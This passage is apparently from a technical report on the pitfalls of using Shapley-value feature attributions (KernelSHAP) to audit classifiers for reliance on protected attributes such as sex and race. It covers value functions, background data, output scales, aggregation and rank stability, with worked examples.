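| Model | Interventional, $x_1$ | Interventional, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.798 | 0.319 | 0.575 |
| $x_2 - 0.4x_1$ | 0.319 | 0.798 | 0.128 | 0.457 |

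When the model starts to use the attribute, the attribute's interventional importance rises from zero, but its conditional importance falls by more than half. An auditor who compared the two models by conditional importance would wrongly conclude that the first model, which does not use the attribute, relies on it more.

### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the best-known defence of interventional values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Sex may influence occupation, but changing the entry for sex does not change the entry for occupation. If an analyst sets some inputs and lets the rest vary as they usually do, the expected output is $v_{\text{int}}$. Calculating it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world. They conclude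 that the software was right and the theory behind it was wrong, and they warn against "improving" KernelSHAP with conditional distributions.

Rozenfeld explains where the factor of one half comes from. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, one might always reveal $x_1$ first, which gives it $0.8x_1$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, one would reveal $x_1$ second, which gives it nothing. The conditional Shapley value is the average of the two. When $x_1$ is sex and $x_2$ is occupation, half of the calculation therefore rests on the idea that occupation causes sex. Keeping only the sensible order, with sex revealed first, gives importances of 0.638 for sex and 0.479 for occupation, so the feature that the model ignores now ranks first. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops a related approach that deliberately counts indirect effects, but it needs assumptions about the causes.

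In an audit, the main danger of conditional values is that they can wrongly suggest that a model uses the protected attribute. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, and sex was not one of them, but the conditional method still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features. They warn that in a fairness analysis this could lead people to believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it does not use.

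Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional attribution, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when feature $i$ is set to its mean $\mu_i$.

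Their second application was biological discovery, where the explanation should be true to the data. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

### The case for conditional values

Interventional values depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of features. Rozenfeld, who still prefers interventional values, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. In census data, a hybrid row might describe a female husband. Such rows don't appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still count towards the average.

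Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often splicing values from different rows produces a wrong explanation. They generated data with 20 strongly related features and made 1% of the rows outliers by giving the first five features values that clashed with the rest. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier would give these five features the five largest attributions. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, because splicing made ordinary rows look like outliers. Conditional values had a far lower error rate.

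Aas and colleagues had already reported that KernelSHAP can be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model, but they measured error against the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues instead took $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the truth and found that the conditional method was the inaccurate one. Each result depended on the choice of reference values, so the finding by Aas and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. The outlier experiment is more persuasive because its correct answer doesn't come from either formula.

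Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its use of sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values explained both networks similarly. By the definition of reliance, a true zero would be the right answer, since the network would no longer respond to the entry for sex. But an auditor who stopped there would miss that it treated nearly everyone as before. (Hybrid rows also create a way to mask real reliance on the attribute.)

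More generally, two models that agree on all realistic inputs have identical conditional attributions, even if they work differently inside. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it is a serious limitation when diagnosing reliance. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, conditional values can't distinguish a model that uses $x_1$ from one that uses $x_2$.

### Objections to both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between interventional and conditional methods a catch-22. They object to the unrealistic rows that the interventional method creates, but they also show that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose that sex contributes 0.4 in absolute value to every prediction and schooling 0.3, and that the two are independent and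 their effects additive. If the analyst adds a column that duplicates sex, the conditional method splits the 0.4 equally between the two copies, so sex drops to 0.2 and ranks below schooling. The interventional values would stay the same as long as the model ignored the new column.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They found classifiers for which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value.

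Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two binary inputs. It returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. Its Shapley value is

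$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0,$$

and the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25. The inputs are independent, so the interventional and conditional values coincide, and switching from one to the other wouldn't help.

The calculation is correct, but it measures something other than logical relevance. It divides up the gap between this person's output and the average, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The example also concerns only one person, which matters for an audit. Averaging the absolute attributions over all four combinations gives 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the first feature's importance is no longer zero. The example is a good reason not to treat a single attribution as proof that an attribute was irrelevant to a decision about someone, but a weaker argument against using averages to detect reliance.

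The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function, not to Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing that function with one based on whether a coalition is sufficient for the prediction. The replacement would change what the attributions mean, and the standard KernelSHAP software doesn't compute it.

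### Which value function suits an audit

Interventional values are the better choice for checking whether the model relies on a protected attribute. The interventional method changes the attribute's entry while the other inputs stay fixed, so an attribute that the model ignores always gets a value of zero. However, some of the changes produce inputs that describe implausible people.

Conditional values are suited to testing whether the model's outputs carry information about the attribute, including through proxies. They can assign importance to a column that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, which did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received conditional importance because it correlated with the other features. They suggest using this to detect bias in models that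 had a sensitive feature removed, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

A non-zero conditional attribution doesn't show that the model relies on the attribute, because it partly measures disparity. When sex is the only present feature, the expected output for a woman is the average output for women. In the employment example with 100 women and 100 men, the classifier labelled 36% of the women and 52% of the men as employed, or 44% overall. Revealing sex first contributes −0.08 for every woman and +0.08 for every man, whatever caused the gap. With $M$ features, this contribution has weight $1/M$ in the attribution for sex.

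Conditional Shapley values can also credit other columns with the attribute's importance. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested classifiers that depended only on race. Conditional values gave similar importance to columns that the classifiers did not use but that correlated with race. As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping the interventional approach but restricting it to realistic inputs, which a second model must identify.

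Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because analysts usually have to estimate the conditional distributions. Using only the rows that match the explained person exactly doesn't work for continuous features. If each of her values is unique, the only matching row is her own. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result, making sex exactly as important as body mass index. The R package by Jullum and colleagues offers two better methods. One simulates the absent features from an estimated distribution, and the other trains a regression to predict the model's output from the present features alone. Either way, the attributions then depend on an additional model that may be wrong.

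An auditor can compute both interventional and conditional importance. A near-zero interventional importance with a sizeable conditional one, as in the first row of the table for the linear models, suggests that the model gets its information about the attribute from proxies. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) presents a method based on this idea that reports the two parts separately. *DynSHAP* (2026) still describes the broader dispute as an ongoing debate.

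### Choosing the background data

An interventional attribution explains how a person's output differs from the average output over the background data. The choice of background rows therefore determines whom the analyst compares her with. Suppose that a model computes the score

$$0.20 + 0.10 \times (\text{man}) + 0.02 \times (\text{years of schooling}),$$

where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. Women have 12 years of schooling on average and men 14. A woman with 15 years has a score of 0.50. Three backgrounds give three explanations:

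| Background | Baseline | Sex | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.51 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Women only | 0.44 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Men only | 0.58 | −0.10 | +0.02 |

When the background is the whole population, sex matters slightly more than schooling. It doesn't matter at all when the background is other women, and it matters five times as much as schooling when the background is men. The first row is the average of the other two because an interventional attribution is always the average of the attributions computed against each background row separately. Sundararajan and Najmi call the single-row version Baseline Shapley. In this model, if a share $p$ of the background rows are men, every woman's attribution for sex is $-0.10p$.

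All three explanations are correct, but they suit different purposes. A mixed background shows how sex moves a person's score away from the overall average. With men as the reference, the attribution shows how much lower a woman's score is because her value for sex differs from theirs. A same-sex background helps explain differences among women but can't reveal reliance on sex. If an analyst explained women against women and men against men, sex would have an importance of exactly zero however strongly the model used it.

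A single reference row causes a similar problem. If the person being explained has the same value for a feature as the reference, switching that feature on changes nothing and its attribution is zero. The SHAP documentation mentions using all zeros as the background. If the data encode women as 0, every woman then gets an attribution of zero for sex. Another common choice, the population average, can create a reference person whose sex is 0.5. A linear model handles this sensibly, but a decision tree must send the row down either the male or the female branch, and everyone of that sex then gets an attribution of zero for sex.

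SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. A summary needs far fewer model queries, but a few centres may not preserve the mix of sexes or the relations between sex and other features, and that can change the ranking. A random sample that preserves the proportion of each sex is easier to interpret.

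### Score, log-odds or decision

When a classifier applies a cutoff to a probability, an analyst can explain the probability, the decision, or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. Suppose that a logistic regression adds 1 to the log-odds of every applicant recorded as a man, and that the cutoff is a probability of 0.6. Changing the entry for sex then has these effects on two applicants:

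| Applicant | Probability as a woman | Probability as a man | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | Changes from no to yes |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | Yes both times |

On the log-odds scale, sex matters equally for both applicants. On the probability scale, it matters about eight times as much for the borderline applicant, and on the decision scale it matters only for her. The scale also affects how features rank, since a feature that strongly affects applicants whose outcome is nearly certain can rank high on log-odds and low on probabilities.

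By default, SHAP explains the output of the analyst's function without converting it. The logit link option produces attributions in log-odds, but it averages the background rows' probabilities before converting them. For two background rows with log-odds of 0 and 4, averaging the log-odds directly gives a baseline of 2. With the link, the average probability is 0.74, which gives a baseline of only 1.05 in log-odds. A logistic regression is additive when the log-odds are averaged directly but not when the link is used, so two analysts who both report log-odds can get different attributions.

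The choice of which output to explain matters most when a correction step adjusts decisions by group, as when Hardt, Price and Srebro used separate cutoffs to even out error rates. Suppose a score depends only on schooling and takes the values 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, which are equally common among women and men. The classifier approves women who score at least 0.40 and men who score at least 0.50. If an analyst explains the score rather than the decision, sex gets an attribution of zero for everyone.

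Now explain the decision, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, for a woman with a score of 0.45. Half of all applicants get approval, two-thirds of the women do, and so do half of the people with her score. Her attribution for sex is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac13,$$

twice the 1/6 that schooling receives. Averaged over all six combinations of sex and score, the importance of sex is 0.167, compared with 0.389 for schooling. The zero was correct for the score, but the classifier as a whole relies on sex.

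Fairness metrics such as the average odds difference are calculated from the final decisions, so an analyst who wants to relate a rank to such a metric should explain the decisions as well. In that explanation, however, a feature that shifts scores without moving anyone across the cutoff gets no credit. The abrupt cutoff also creates strong interactions between features, which increase KernelSHAP's sampling error. If the correction makes some decisions at random, the analyst can explain the probability of a positive decision instead.

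KernelSHAP has to query the scoring model and the correction as one function. That function must take sex as an input even if the scoring model doesn't use it, because the correction does.

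## Averaging the attributions and ranking the attribute

KernelSHAP produces one attribution for each feature and each person, so explaining 1,000 people with 12 features yields 12,000 numbers. Averaging their absolute values for each feature discards information, and so does ranking the features by those averages. The rank also depends on factors that have little to do with how strongly the model responds to the protected attribute, such as group sizes and how the developer coded the columns.

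### Mean absolute importance

Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the attribution of feature $j$ in the explanation of person $i$. With $m$ explained people, the mean absolute importance of the feature is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}| .$$

The feature with the largest $I_j$ has rank 1. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that scientists in many fields now sort and select features this way, although SHAP began as a tool for explaining single predictions. The SHAP library also ranks features this way by default. According to its *bar plot* guide, the library draws at most ten bars unless the analyst asks for more, so a protected attribute ranked twelfth has no bar of its own.

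Here are invented attributions for four people:

| Person | Sex | Schooling | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Second woman | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| First man | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Second man | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute importance | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

Sex ranks first, even though the largest single attribution in the table belongs to schooling.

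The row of zeros explains why analysts take absolute values. In an additive model, an interventional attribution measures how far a feature moves someone from the background average. If the explained people also serve as the background, these movements cancel exactly, and the signed average is zero for every feature. (Absolute values also stop estimation errors from cancelling, so noise alone can give a feature some importance.)

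Unlike the individual attributions, the importance doesn't show the direction of the effect. If the signs in the sex column were reversed, the model would favour women instead of men, but the importance of sex would still be 0.050. An auditor who sees only the ranking can't tell a penalty for women from a bonus of the same size, even if a developer added the bonus to make the outcomes fairer.

Some features have no single direction at all. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model that uses the square of one feature and a second feature linearly:

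$$f = a\,(x_1^2 - 1) + c\,x_2 .$$

Let both features be independent and standard normal, with $a = -1$ and $c = 1$. Their importances are 0.97 and 0.80, so $x_1$ ranks first. But high and low values of $x_1$ lower the output equally, so a linear regression fitted to the model's output gives $x_1$ a coefficient of zero. Age could behave like this in a model that prefers middle-aged applicants to young and old ones. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting this coefficient next to each importance, along with a measure of how well the regression reproduces the model.

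### What the rank leaves out

Sorting the features discards the sizes of the importances and the gaps between them. Sex ranks second in both of these models:

| Feature | Importance in model A | Importance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sex | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Working hours | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Sex matters about eight times as much in model A as in model B. In model A it is nearly as important as schooling, and a small sampling error could rank it first. In model B its importance is close to that of age, so such an error could just as easily move it down to third.

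An attribute's rank can also change when its importance doesn't. Suppose sex has an importance of 0.30 and occupation 0.60, so sex ranks second. If the developer replaces occupation with three columns of 0.20 each, sex moves up to first. If occupation instead has an importance of 1.20 and is split into three columns of 0.40 each, sex drops to fourth. A rank therefore means little without the number of features ranked. The logistic regression in Seldon's tutorial on the Adult census data, *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, has 12 features if each categorical variable counts as one, or 49 if each of its columns counts separately.

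### Small groups

An attribute's mean absolute importance depends on how common the attribute is as well as how strongly the model uses it. This relationship is easy to derive for a linear model of the log-odds. Let $A$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let $p$ be the proportion of the population in the group, and let $b$ be the coefficient of $A$. We use the whole population as the background data and explain the model's prediction for each person in it.

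The average of $A$ is $p$, so the interventional attribution, $b(A-p)$, is $b(1-p)$ for a member and $-bp$ for a non-member. Members make up a share $p$ of the population, and the mean absolute importance is

$$I_A = p\cdot|b|(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot|b|p = 2p(1-p)\,|b| .$$

As in the example of the unused attribute and its proxy, a standard normal feature with coefficient $g$ has an importance of about $0.798\,|g|$. With $b = 1$, the two importances compare as follows:

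| Share of members | Attribution for members | Attribution for others | Importance of $A$ | $g$ that gives a normal feature the same importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.500 | 0.63 |
| 20% | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0.320 | 0.40 |
| 5% | +0.95 | −0.05 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 1% | +0.99 | −0.01 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

In every row, changing someone's entry from non-member to member raises the log-odds by 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yet the importance falls from 0.500 to 0.095 as the group shrinks from half of the population to a twentieth. Raising a normally distributed feature with $g = 0.15$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by only 1.16. That feature has an importance of 0.120, so it ranks below the attribute when $p = 0.5$ and above it when $p = 0.05$.

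A member's attribution grows as the group shrinks, because the background contains fewer members. The average still falls, because nearly everyone is now a non-member with an attribution close to zero.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) warned in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a single importance number mixes up the size of an effect with its prevalence. They plotted every person's attributions for a model that predicted mortality from 79 features in a sample of 14,407 Americans. Many medical measurements mattered little for most people but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few. The researchers therefore prefer a plot with one dot per person to a bar chart of averages.

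A rare attribute's low average correctly reflects how little of the variation in scores it accounts for across the whole population. But an auditor usually wants to know how differently the model treats members of the group, and the average is misleading for that purpose. The average odds difference compares rates within each group, so it doesn't shrink just because one group is small. A classifier can therefore have a large gap in error rates even though the attribute that causes it ranks low. The formula also complicates comparisons between datasets, since an attribute may rank lower in one only because it has fewer members there.

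The choice of background enters the formula as well. If members make up a share $q$ of the background and $p$ of the explained people, the importance is

$$|b|\,\bigl[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\bigr].$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members in the background, the mean absolute attribution is $|b|/2$ whatever the value of $p$. An analyst can therefore balance the background to remove the effect of group size, but doing so can also raise the attribute's rank. A report should therefore give the group's share of both the background and the people explained. The formulas are exact when the analyst averages log-odds directly. On the probability scale, each person's attribution also depends on their other features.

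### Duplicate columns

An attribute can lose its place in the ranking when several columns carry the same signal. Suppose that a model of the log-odds gives sex a coefficient of 1, and that half of the people are women. The developer then adds two exact copies of the sex column and retrains with a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients by penalising their squares. Such a penalty spreads a coefficient evenly over identical columns. Ignoring any small change in the total, the importances become:

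| Feature | One column for sex | Three identical columns for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.50 | 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167 |
| Schooling | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Working hours | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sex drops from first place to third, fourth and fifth across its three columns, while everyone's prediction stays the same. The model uses all three columns, so the drop occurs even with interventional values. Trees have no rule for sharing a signal evenly, so a forest may split it among the copies more or less arbitrarily.

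*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst et al., 2020) shows the same problem with Shapley values that divide up predictive performance instead of a model's outputs. In its small example, the outcome is positive if $f_1$ and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are positive. The scores are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three copies of $f_1$ lowered the score of each of its four versions to 0.15 and raised the scores of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18. In the same test on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients, adding copies of the top-ranked gene moved the third-ranked gene into first place.

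Their solution is to score a feature by the most it adds to any set of other features, a number that copies of the feature can't reduce. They designed this score for scientists who want to know which genes relate to a disease. An auditor who wants to know how much a particular model uses sex can more simply treat all the copies as one feature.

Importance summed over correlated features can be steadier than the importance of each feature alone. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) analysed a random forest for monitoring water quality, in which each of several sensor readings came with five correlated copies. When importance was summed over each reading and its copies, temperature had 50% of the total, dissolved solids 33%, gas resistance 9% and humidity 7%. The ranks of individual copies weren't stable, but the four readings kept the same order after the researchers removed the copies and retrained the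 model.

Datasets seldom contain an exact copy of a protected attribute, but they often contain columns closely related to it. The relationship column in the Adult data contains the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal a married person's sex. Which columns to group with sex is a matter of judgement. The SHAP library can group features by redundancy, which it measures by training a small model on each feature and checking how well that feature can substitute for the others. SHAP's guide reports that only relationship and marital status were more than 50% redundant in the Adult data. The test measures redundancy for predicting income, so it can miss a column that reveals sex but also helps predict income in other ways.

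### Adding up the columns for race

A categorical feature such as race usually enters a model through one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column, though developers often leave out one category as the reference. To calculate the importance of race as a whole, an analyst should add each person's signed attributions across the columns, take the absolute value of the sum, and then average over people.

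Suppose that 70% of people are White, 20% Black and 10% Asian, with White as the reference category. The model subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of anyone recorded as Black or Asian. The attributions are:

| Person's race | Black column | Asian column | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Black | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Asian | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Mean absolute importance | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

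A Black person gets a small positive attribution for not being Asian, which partly offsets the large negative one for being Black. Summing the signed attributions accounts for this offset. Adding the two columns' importances instead gives 0.25, which is too high because taking absolute values discards the signs. Leaving the columns separate understates the importance of race, since a feature with an importance of 0.18 would outrank both columns even though it matters less than race.

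The importances of the separate columns also depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of reference category. If the developer makes Asian the reference category instead of White, an equivalent model has an importance of 0.21 for the White column and zero for the Black column. The signed sum gives an importance of 0.21 with either reference category.

For a model that isn't additive, even the signed sum can be wrong. If a person's score rises by 0.30 only when both race columns and schooling are present, treating the columns as three players gives each of them 0.10, so race gets 0.20 and schooling 0.10. With race as a single player, race and schooling each get 0.15. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that adding up the columns' Shapley values recovers the value of the original feature. It recommends the Owen value, which divides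 the credit between groups of columns before dividing it within each group. The Owen values for the race columns add up to what race would receive as a single player.

*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) compares summing the Shapley values of a feature's columns with treating those columns as a single player. The comparison used a random forest trained on marital status, type of employer, race and education from the Adult data. Across predictions for 5,000 people, the two methods ordered the features differently in 10% of cases. For one person, education was important under the first method and unimportant under the second. These rankings were for individuals, and averaging over many people could make the difference smaller or larger.

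Grouping the columns is easy in KernelSHAP because the analyst can switch them on and off together. The Alibi library accepts a list of groups. With other software, the analyst can explain a function that takes the original features and does the encoding internally. Grouping also prevents impossible rows in which someone is coded as both Black and Asian.

Seldon's tutorial compares summing with grouping for a logistic regression on the Adult data. Both rank sex fifth and race last of 12 features, as expected for a model that adds up its columns on the log-odds scale. The tutorial then compares this ranking with supposedly exact Shapley values, which put race sixth, and concludes that KernelSHAP underestimated race, partly because of the small background sample. But the "exact" calculation multiplies each coefficient by the column's value without subtracting the column's average. For the White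 column, which is 1 in 85% of the training rows and has coefficient $b$, this omission raises the importance from $0.25|b|$ to $0.85|b|$. Race's sixth place is therefore poor evidence that KernelSHAP underestimated it.

### Binning age and coding race

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines how ordinary decisions about coding features affect attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues used two tasks based on the 2018 American Community Survey for Virginia. In ACS Income (46,144 people, 8 features), the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. In ACS Public Coverage (25,524 people, 16 features), it predicts whether a person has public health insurance. For both tasks, they one-hot encoded the categorical features and trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

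In their clearest example, age was the most important feature for one person in ACS Income, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 equal-width bins of about six years each and replaced every age with the median of its bin, without changing the model. Age's weight for this person dropped to 0.37, and its rank fell to fifth.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical 30-year-old loan applicant. If most applicants are older, her exact age is unusual and receives a large attribution. If the explanation records only that she is under 50, she looks like most other applicants, and her age seems to matter much less.

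In their larger experiments, they retrained the model for each way of binning age in ACS Income, using either bins of equal width or bins with roughly equal numbers of people. With more bins, age's attributions grew on average and age moved closer to the top of people's rankings. Compared with the model trained on exact ages, using five or ten bins shifted age's rank by as many as 20 positions for some people. That shift is less dramatic than it sounds, because ACS Income has only eight original features, so the positions must count one-hot columns separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

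Retraining makes these results harder to interpret. A model that receives only five age brackets has less information about age and may actually rely on it less, in which case a lower rank is correct. The example with the fixed model is better evidence that coding alone can change an explanation, but it concerns only one person. The reported shifts are also in ranks within individual explanations, and the rank by mean absolute importance could shift less.

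The ACS Income model initially used four categories for race (White, Black, Asian and Other). Hwang and colleagues retrained it with a single category set against everyone else, and the average attribution for race fell in every case. With White people against the rest, the average fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. With Asian people against the rest, both the average and the number of people with race in first place fell considerably. For the few who still had race in first place, however, its average attribution was larger than with four categories. This fits the prevalence formula, which predicts that a small group will have a low overall average but large attributions for its members. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people could bring the importance of race close to zero.

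An audit report should therefore describe how the developer coded the protected attribute, and an auditor who compares two models should make sure that both use the same categories and bins.

### Shares and group averages

A feature's share is its importance divided by the total importance of all features. Shares show the size of the gaps between features, which ranks omit. Sex ranked second in both model A and model B, but its share is 45% in A and 9% in B. If an attribute's signal is spread over several identical columns with effects in the same direction, their combined share is the same as if the signal were in one column.

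The percentages are harder to interpret. Signed attributions add up to the difference between a person's output and the baseline, but the sum of absolute attributions has no comparably clear meaning. *Regional Explanations* (2026) contrasts absolute attributions with Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the output and so give true percentages of it. The two methods can rank features differently. For example, if the attribute has $p = 0.05$ and $b = 1$ and an independent normal feature has $g = 0.15$, the attribute has 44% of the total mean absolute importance and ranks second. But its variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, compared with $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ for the normal feature, so it has 68% of the variance and ranks first. The ranking changes because variance squares the effects, which gives more weight to rare but large ones.

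Another option is to average each feature's rank across people. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score AI systems' answers, reports the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks next to its mean absolute value. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to high ranks, even if they are occasional. A feature that ranks first for 5% of people and twentieth for everyone else has an ordinary average rank of 19 but a harmonic mean of about 10, which would place it above a feature that ranks twelfth for everyone. The study also reports the correlation between a feature's values and its attributions, which shows the direction of the effect that absolute values leave out.

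For a protected attribute, the most useful addition is to average within each group. The SHAP library can draw separate bars for women and men, and SHAP also has a function that plots the difference between two groups' average signed attributions. For the linear model with $b = 1$, these measures give:

| Measure for the attribute | Members are 50% | Members are 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute importance, everyone | 0.50 | 0.095 |
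| Mean absolute importance, members | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute importance, others | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two groups, weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference between the groups' signed averages | 1 | 1 |

The normal feature with $g = 0.15$ has an importance of 0.120 in both groups if it is independent of membership. When members are 5% of the population, the attribute therefore ranks first among members and second among everyone else, but the overall ranking shows only the majority's order. The last two rows don't depend on group size, so they are fairer for comparing datasets.

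Because of the efficiency property, the signed differences for all the features also add up to the gap between the groups' average outputs. If the analyst explains the classifier's yes-or-no decision, this total is the demographic parity gap. It measures a gap in true or false positive rates only if the analyst first restricts the comparison to people with the same true label.

Group averages need enough people in each group. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, a medical study that reports attributions separately by sex and education, advises caution about its smaller subgroups. Seldon's tutorial explained predictions for 128 people, of whom 105 were White, 20 Black, two Asian or Pacific Islander and one American Indian. The last two groups are too small for a useful average. An analyst can avoid this by drawing a separate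 sample of people to explain from each group instead of one random sample from the whole population.

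## Checking whether the rank is stable

Audits often report a single rank for the protected attribute, as the 14-classifier study did, but repeating the procedure might produce a different rank. The rank can vary by chance with the coalitions KernelSHAP samples, the rows in the background data, the people whose predictions the analyst explains, and the training of the model. Explaining more people reduces only part of this variation.

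### Four sources of variation

If KernelSHAP draws new coalitions for each person, the errors in different people's attributions are independent. They tend to cancel in a signed average but not in an average of absolute values. Evaluating every coalition removes these errors. The error from explaining only a sample of people shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of people explained.

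Error from the background data behaves differently, because everyone's explanation normally uses the same rows. Take the linear model of the log-odds again, with a coefficient of 1 for an attribute that 20% of the population have. Its importance is $\hat p(1-\hat q) + (1-\hat p)\hat q$, where $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the shares of members among the explained people and in the background. This comes to 0.32 when both shares are exactly 20%. In a random sample of 100 rows, the share of members has a standard error of 0.04. Near 20%, a change in either share alters the importance by 0.6 times as much, which gives these standard errors:

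| People explained | Background rows | Model queries per coalition | Error from people | Error from background | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Explaining 100 times as many people reduces the combined error by less than a third. Explaining ten times as many people with ten times as many background rows takes the same number of queries but reduces the error by more than two-thirds.

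Background error can change the ranking even if the analyst explains the whole population. Suppose the model also uses a 0/1 feature that equals 1 for half the population and has a coefficient of 0.6. By the same formula, this feature's importance is 0.30 whatever the background, so the protected attribute should rank above it. But if only 16 of the 100 background rows are members, the attribute's importance falls to 0.296 and it ranks below the feature. A random background of 100 rows has 16 or fewer members about 19% of the time. With 1,000 rows, the order would reverse less than 1% of the time. In this model, the analyst could also remove the error by choosing exactly 20 members for every 100 rows.

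Retraining changes the model itself, which can change a feature's rank. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults, compared the rankings from 100 trained models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but a column for repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15 to 61. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features for every pair of 20 training seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.917 for a linear model but only 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles, mainly because the many features with almost no importance changed ranks between seeds.

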